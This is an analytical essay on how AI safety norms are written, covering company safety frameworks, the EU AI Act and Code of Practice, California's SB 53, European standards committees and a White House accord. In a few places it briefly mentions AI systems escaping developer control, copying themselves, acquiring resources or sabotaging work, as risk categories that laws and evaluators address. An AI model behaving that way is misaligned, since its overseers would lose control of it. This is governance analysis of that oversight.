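# Who writes AI safety norms, and whether independent academic experts can stabilise them

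## AI safety norms and the case for independent experts

An AI safety norm is a statement, binding or not, of what a developer should do to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Developers here are the companies (called "providers" in EU law) that train the advanced general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. A typical norm is that a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, or protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Such norms appear in documents with very different legal force. Developers wrote many of the first ones, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since drawn on them. This raises the questions of whether it matters that the regulated firms wrote so much of the text, and whether academics who do not depend on those firms could give it a settled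 meaning.

### The documents, from least to most binding

The safety framework, at the bottom of the scale, is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what follows if a model has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. If a model can do X, the policy requires safeguards Y. Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that does AI research on its own. In May 2025 it applied a higher tier of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant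 threshold. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025. Nobody outside the company can enforce a framework that stands alone, except through general law against deceiving customers or investors. The company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and can also change the threshold.

Industry guidance comes from companies acting together. Early in 2026, after Chinese firms and local governments rushed to adopt an AI agent called OpenClaw, the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance advised organisations to monitor it in real time and shut down abnormal behaviour at once. The alliance has no evident power to punish anyone who ignores this advice. Much the same is true of joint pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks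 below their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise to publish.

The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute, the EU AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its safety chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of expert working groups. A provider that follows the chapter sorts risks into tiers by measurable capability, including at least one tier that current models have not reached. It also reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which is two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed the Code and Meta declined.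 The Commission enforces the Act and has said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

Technical standards specify procedures and measurements that a legislature would leave out of a law. China's GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025, covers 31 categories of risk in generative AI services, from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. Most of them concern content, discrimination and service reliability, with little attention to catastrophe. The standard is only recommended, but it gives concrete criteria for the security assessment required by China's Interim Measures of August 2023. Under the Measures, providers of public-facing models with influence on public opinion must register and pass that assessment before release. Regulators can therefore enforce much of the standard through the Measures. In the EU's version of this arrangement,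 a firm that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, is presumed to comply with the law once the standard is officially recognised.

Statutes such as the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) bind directly. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for civil penalties under SB 53, but employees who assess or manage serious risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York's RAISE Act, whose text is nearly identical to SB 53's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

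### The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The Act creates two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and heavier duties apply. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that about 33 models were above that threshold in July 2025. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

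A provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and then do four things, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces from the Act:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
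- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- keep up "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

Much of this depends on open-ended legal terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate", which specify no test or level, so somebody must supply their content from outside the text. Soder and Prović explain that the vagueness was deliberate, because rules that are too specific go out of date before anyone applies them, though rules that are too vague leave companies guessing. European standards bodies would normally fill the gap, but they can take years, so the Act allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must persuade the Commission that it has some other adequate means.

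These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Officials plan to start with technical dialogue with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls their "first tool of choice", and to use the formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. So for now, officials and companies are working out much of what the Act means in practice by talking to each other.

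### SB 53, and how a company policy becomes a legal yardstick

SB 53 covers fewer firms. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law targets catastrophic risk, which the legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

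*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, chiefly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far third parties took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a danger.

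The statute requires a developer to have thresholds but lets the developer decide how high to set them. Yet a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue cutoff. The Attorney General can thus hold a company to promises it first made voluntarily on its website. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model, and a second promises only to consider outside testing. Both then release a model after only internal tests. The first has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

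A developer may also change the framework it is measured against without anyone's approval. The statute requires it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The statute also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Soder and Prović similarly observe that the framework called for in the EU Code mirrors the policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, while adding detail such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. By late 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offered developers a template taken mainly from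 the EU Code, and secondarily from SB 53 and the common elements of existing company policies, so a developer that adopts it is following rules that were themselves based on industry practice.

### The argument for independent experts

If the law refers back to company documents and uses phrases such as "state of the art", someone has to decide what those documents and phrases require. One proposal is to give this job to independent experts, meaning specialists whose income, access and career do not depend on the firms whose conduct is at issue. Independence in this sense comes in degrees. The argument for the proposal has four premises and a conclusion.

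1. Developers write most of the operative content of AI safety norms: the thresholds, tests and safeguards that determine what a company does.
2. Their authorship tilts that content and leaves it easy to change.
3. Some experts are both independent enough and informed enough to interpret the norms.
4. What those experts write can gain authority over firms, regulators and courts.

Independent experts can therefore stabilise AI safety norms. Stabilising a norm means making its meaning predictable while still allowing its content to change, provided the changes are visible and reasoned.

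Suppose a provider evaluates a model with a test its own staff designed, and claims that the test reflects the state of the art. The Commission could dispute the claim only by opening a case, and only for that provider. A group of academics could instead publish a commentary, meaning expert writing on what a norm means, how it applies to a case or whether it is adequate. They would set out which tests the field accepts for the risk in question, which it has abandoned and why. If providers and officials came to rely on the commentary, everyone would know in advance roughly what "state of the art" requires. When the accepted tests changed, the academics would have to explain the difference in the next edition.

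The conclusion that experts can stabilise the norms is weaker than the claim that they will, and it depends on all four premises. The first two describe a problem and the last two a remedy. Somebody could accept that developers write most of the content and still reject premise 2, since a company with good engineers and a reputation to protect might write good thresholds. Premise 2 also contains two complaints that need different remedies. An outside reading can expose a change that a company would rather not discuss, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It does less to correct a slanted threshold, which can stay slanted even if everyone reads it the same way. Commentators who want to correct the slant must also judge whether the norm is good enough.

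Premise 3 looks the weakest because the company that trained a model holds the best evidence about it. An academic who needs the company's permission to see that evidence gives up some independence to become informed.

Premise 4 has an encouraging but partial precedent. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of scholars to advise on a replacement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles, and the legislature copied part of the fourth almost word for word into the findings that open SB 53. The scholars did influence the law's text, but they were advising lawmakers at a governor's request before the law existed. Telling a company or a court, uninvited, what an existing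 law means is different and probably harder.

### The rival view

Opponents argue that developers should keep writing the norms and that the norms should stay loose. One of their arguments is that developers know more, because they run the training, see the failed tests and learn of strange behaviour long before anyone else. An outsider's interpretation of "adequate safeguards" may rest on published results about last year's models. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who want independent checks, recommend building on industry expertise.

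An authoritative commentary could also come too early. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and see no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. If nobody knows which tests predict harm, a commentary could entrench a guess. Loose norms let companies try different approaches and drop the bad ones. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of safety frameworks, argued that voluntary adoption could produce prototypes for later regulation. SB 53 is fair evidence that it did, since legislators in 2025 would have had much less to copy without the company policies of 2023.

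This is a serious case, but some industry insiders did not fully accept it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics, called self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. The paper called for standards that could change quickly and proposed that companies share the writing of them with others.

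The argument from knowledge is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. It is weaker on whether the evidence is enough to justify a release, because that depends on how much risk other people should bear, and training the model gives a company no special insight into that. However, the two questions can rarely be fully separated, which is a problem for defenders of independent experts, because nobody can judge whether the evidence is enough without seeing it.

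The definition of stability above allows norms to change, as long as the changes are public and come with reasons. Timing is still a concern, though a smaller one. Once companies and officials have organised their work around a commentary, revising it disrupts that work, and the resulting delay could do harm in a field where a test can become useless within months.

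## Who the authors are: drafting, supplying, interpreting and revising

Premise 1 is that developers write most of the operative content of AI safety norms. Testing it requires dividing "write" into four acts (drafting, supplying, interpreting and revising), because different people can perform each one.

- Drafting is choosing the words of the text.
- Supplying is providing the ideas, evidence and earlier texts that the drafters work from.
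- Interpreting is deciding what the text means in a particular case.
- Revising is changing the text afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a company promises to withhold any model that gives "significant help" to someone building a biological weapon. The company's policy team drafts the promise and chooses the word "significant". A university biologist supplies the idea of measuring help by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. When the results come in, a committee of executives decides whether a 20 percent improvement is significant, and therefore whether the public gets the model. A year later, the board replaces "significant" with "decisive".

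### Safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies draft their own safety frameworks, but part of the idea for them came from outside. Anthropic worked on its September 2023 policy with METR, a non-profit evaluator that was then a project of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals. METR's staff had been testing whether language models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, they published their own account of what such a policy should contain, for any developer to use. Anthropic modelled its rising levels of protection loosely on the biosafety levels that US health agencies set for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. The British government added pressure before its AI summit in November 2023 by asking leading companies to publish their safety policies and listing the practices it wanted them to cover.

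These outsiders gained no comparable role in interpreting or revising. METR could comment on Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, or on its decision to drop the pledge to pause in 2026, but could not block either. Companies across an industry can therefore adopt an outside supplier's idea while still deciding the details that determine its effect, such as how much help with a weapon is too much.

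Companies also write guidance together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on what a safety framework should contain, how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to use outside assessors. Its members fund and govern it, and their specialists supply much of the evidence, since they have run most of the tests. Outside scientists can contribute, but they don't control what appears under the Forum's name. Each member decides how the guidance applies to its own models.

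The Forum cannot punish anyone, but its guidance could gain some legal weight. A developer that must account for "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53 would naturally turn to documents that its main competitors had agreed on.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, which also helped found the Forum, on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a later report with more details by The Information, a technology news outlet. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards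 for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan's outlet had not verified them.

The companies took FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, as their model. Nearly every broker that deals with the American public must by law belong to FINRA, which writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, generally has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. Stan recounts that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

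Without that oversight, the Authority would copy FINRA's system of industry-written rules without its public supervisor. Unless Congress made membership compulsory, a company that disliked a ruling could leave. Nobody has yet explained what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Even so, it would give the companies, acting jointly, more control over interpretation than they have now, because they would draft the testing standards and choose who is qualified to audit against them.

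In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also opposed a regulator under White House control, but called for independent standard-setting as well as independent auditing. The reported plan provides for outside auditors, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the companies would help set the standards.

On 29 September, days after The Information's report, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

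- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevent them from hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another.

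Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies, analyses the pact's wording. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers, which is an opinion that nobody can breach. The former official found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. On this reading, their firmest promise is to keep writing the norms. That is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also call themselves "committed to doing this" in a sentence near the end, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, though that sentence gives no date or measure.

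The auditor's task is narrow too. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control worked as intended. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that each company may choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a way to avoid the pitfalls of state licensing. It also raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its public promises. That would give an agency, and eventually a court, some part in interpreting the accord, though it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

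Joint drafting exposes the companies to legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. US courts have sometimes protected securities self-regulators from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them. An unsupervised AI body would find it harder to claim that protection.

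CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported, from a White House statement, that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The government thus helped set the timetable, but the milestones give no one outside the companies a part in writing the standards.

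### JTC 21, where companies share the room

Europe's standards system gives outsiders a place. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write technical standards for the AI Act, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its harmonised standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or border control, rather than the general-purpose models that safety frameworks cover. Still, the committee shows how authorship works when companies, academics and campaigners work on the same text.

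Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people who took part in JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the participants the Observatory identified. The Observatory is a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying in Brussels, so it had a reason to look for industry dominance. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants and forbid participants to reveal who else attends, so the Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be involved, then added others they found through posts and conference profiles. They could not confirm every claim, and the count dates from about the end of 2024.

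The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part, so the count missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, the corporate share would fall to 39 percent if none of the missing people worked for companies or consultancies, and rise to about 68 percent if all of them did. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. That is doubtful, because a consultant has more to gain than a trade unionist from advertising a seat on the committee. But the Commission acknowledged that industry supplies the majority of participants, and defended this as suited to highly technical work. The pattern is similar in the national standards bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees. Industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, while academics and researchers hold 18 percent of the seats in France and about a fifth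 in Britain.

The number of people present from each group is only a loose guide to who drafts, supplies, interprets or revises the norms. Very few people draft. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty members follow the work and at most five write the standards. National delegations vote on the drafts. The trade union, consumer, environmental and small-business organisations that receive EU funding to take part can argue in the working groups but cannot vote. Large companies can join the national body of every country where they have a branch. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries agreed with one another and all turned out to have the same line manager. The expert was anonymous, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described the same thing on the record. Microsoft staff regularly led at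 least three national delegations, but a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee.

Companies have their greatest advantage in supplying the raw material for standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, explained that work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so set the framework within which everyone else works. Much of the other raw material comes from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, where industry is even more dominant. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO-IEC texts. Company representatives had edited six of the seven such texts with a named editor.

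Two disputes show that a supplier does not always get its way. In the first, large US companies pressed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as the quality-management standard for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. Others objected that the standard judges an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The second dispute was over the word "risk", which in the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights but in the ISO text means risk to the organisation. The ISO meaning would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit, and the Commission confirmed to the Observatory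 that it did not fit the law. In both cases, people outside the large technology companies could correct the supplied text because it had to fit a statute, a constraint that did not apply to anyone drafting a company's own safety framework in 2023.

Once the committee finishes a standard, the Commission decides whether to approve it. Companies then regain much of the control over how to interpret it, because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

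### When official standards are late

JTC 21's parent organisations missed their August 2025 deadline. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), legal scholar Ignacio Cofone uses the delay to argue that providers are now setting the standards by default.

1. Legislators write duties in general terms, such as accuracy, fairness or human oversight.
2. The official standards that should give those terms content arrive late or never arrive.
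3. Providers must show compliance anyway, so each of them documents its own reading of the terms.
4. When a dispute comes, regulators and courts have little else to judge by, and the provider's reading becomes the benchmark.

Cofone's example is a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud. No published standard fixes an acceptable rate of false accusations, so the agency or its vendor writes down a rate and explains why it is reasonable. When the system wrongly flags people, a court must decide whether it was accurate enough, and the only detailed answer available is the one the defendant wrote. The provider has then drafted part of the law while trying to interpret it.

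US employment law is a real example of the first three steps. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial or sexual disparities but does not define how to measure a disparity. Federal agencies filled the gap in 1978 with guidelines on comparing pass rates and validating tests, but they wrote them with pencil-and-paper tests in mind. No agency has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools, so companies that use them work out their own answers.

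Cofone attributes the delay partly to lawyers and engineers describing the same systems in different vocabularies. Engineers ask how a system fails, what makes a good test and how to measure risk before deployment. Lawyers ask who is responsible for a harm, what process a person is owed and how to challenge a decision. Few people know both vocabularies well. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, a lawyer's requirement, and to be accurate, robust and secure. Its drafters did not settle what a provider should do if humans cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. A regulator who cannot translate between the vocabularies also struggles to challenge a provider's account of its own compliance.

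The JTC 21 dispute over "risk" fits this explanation but also shows its limits. Engineers and lawyers used one word for two things, and the engineers' meaning happened to suit companies. A better glossary would have exposed the difference, but it would not have removed anyone's reason to prefer the meaning that was cheaper to comply with. Cofone accepts that standards bodies are short of money and that industry participants have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and he treats vocabulary as a problem that makes both worse. He recommends that legal and technical staff draft provisions together from the start, and that research funders support frameworks both professions can use. Academics would then supply concepts, which is a more modest role than giving binding interpretations.

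His argument is weakest at the fourth step. Cofone cites no court that has adopted a provider's reading of an AI law, and he concedes that what providers write "may not survive judicial or regulatory review". Courts can also consider expert witnesses and competitors' practice, and they can find a whole industry's practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one of Cofone's own examples, suggests something similar. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Cofone observes that the harm built up over years because no outside standard triggered an early correction. But the authority's own idea of acceptable accuracy did not become the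 benchmark, and the affair brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

Events in Europe have also weakened the third step. The EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to catch up before most providers have to certify anything. General-purpose models already have an official text, the Code of Practice, and independent experts chaired its drafting.

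SB 53 already makes the company's own framework the benchmark. Cofone proposes testing whether a rule works by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. SB 53's reporting deadlines pass this test because the legislature set them, but the duty to comply with one's own framework fails it, at least for the thresholds and safeguards the developer chose.

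Premise 1 is therefore true of safety frameworks, true of SB 53 to the extent that it enforces them, and only partly true of European standards. Companies supply most of the people and much of the raw text for those standards, but they have lost arguments over the wording, and the Commission can refuse the result. The premise is better supported for interpretation than for drafting, because in all these arrangements the company is normally the first to decide whether its own system meets the norm, and in most cases nobody outside the company checks that decision before release.

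## What changes when developers write the rules

The first claim in Premise 2 is that developers tilt AI safety norms by writing them. A norm is tilted if it favours the company more than it would if an equally well-informed author with no stake in the result had written it. That alternative version is hypothetical, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from comparing company frameworks with the EU Code, whose drafting independent experts chaired, and some from scoring the frameworks against practice in other dangerous industries. The best measurements come from workplace chemicals and medicine, where researchers have long studied how rules and findings change when an interested party supplies them.

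### How authorship could tilt a norm

One possible cause is that a developer sees all of its own test results and decides which of them outsiders see. In 2026 METR, the evaluator that worked on Anthropic's first policy, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic supplied extensive internal data but kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but readers of the public version cannot judge a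 threshold that rests on the redacted evidence.

A developer can also supply the measure that a rule relies on. OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. If regulators adopted the measure, OpenAI would have influenced every limit, even if someone else chose the numbers.

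Commercial incentives affect the wording and numbers that developers choose. A low threshold makes a company pay for safeguards, or hold back a product, sooner than a high one. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that competition gradually shifts the burden of proof, even if no one acts in bad faith, until the people who want to delay a release must show that it is dangerous. One of their three cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because they are well documented, so the cases show how such a process can work but not how often it ends badly.

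Companies also tend to write down what they already do. This is easy, and they know the procedure is workable, but a rule written this way requires nothing new. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also failed to design some tests around a promised sixfold margin, which was meant to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. The revised policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that rushing made tests worse and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but the company still resolved the mismatch by bringing the rule closer to its practice.

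A developer may also favour rules that its rivals find hard to meet, which can make a norm stricter. Suppose a law requires an outside audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10 percent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. Or suppose a rule requires developers to monitor every use of a model. A company can comply if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

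*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the economist George Stigler's theory of capture to technology law. Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Large firms gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that few people organise against it. Dickinson therefore wants lawmakers to rely on general law, such as the law of negligence, and to write few rules for particular technologies. That would give companies fewer statutes to influence, but they could still write the industry practices that a court might consult when deciding what care was reasonable.

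A strict rule doesn't prove that its author is neutral. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage, and cites a pause in training that it says weakened its own position. A company would make that argument whether it sincerely wanted to be careful or wanted to slow down its rivals.

### Company frameworks beside the EU Code

The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The fourth text, the safety chapter of the EU Code, is an imperfect control because its drafters borrowed from company policies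 and companies commented on the drafts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger threshold lies | Company describes it in words | Company defines "High" and "Critical" levels | Company defines "critical capability levels" | Provider sets measurable tiers for four named risks |
| Who decides that a model has crossed it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | Provider, which must give the Commission its reasons |
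| Whether outside evaluation is required | Only if a model crosses one threshold and the public report is heavily redacted | When the company considers it warranted and feasible | At the company's discretion | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Whether a competitor's conduct can relax a safeguard | Yes, the duty to delay depends on rivals | Yes, on stated conditions | Yes, adoption may depend on the rest of the field | No such clause |

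The four texts differ least on where the threshold lies. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step. The experts who drafted the Code set no such thresholds and left each provider to define its own measurable tiers. A provider could therefore use a slanted threshold in its EU paperwork almost unchanged.

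The Code is stricter about which risks a provider must cover, and names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no row for cyberattack or manipulation. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with further legal requirements in separate documents. The omission may therefore reveal little about what the company does, but it shows that a company writing its own policy can choose which risks the policy covers.

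### Who decides: Anthropic's automated-research threshold

A vague threshold gives power to whoever applies it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such a system could bring all the other dangers forward quickly. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so if it finds a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires two things:

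- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the expected rate, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, such that progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold in a baseline year, so a year at double speed would bring an improvement of about 81-fold (9 × 9), rather than 18-fold.

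METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The central estimate is at the threshold and the range extends well above and below it, so an honest reader could conclude either that the threshold was met or that it wasn't.

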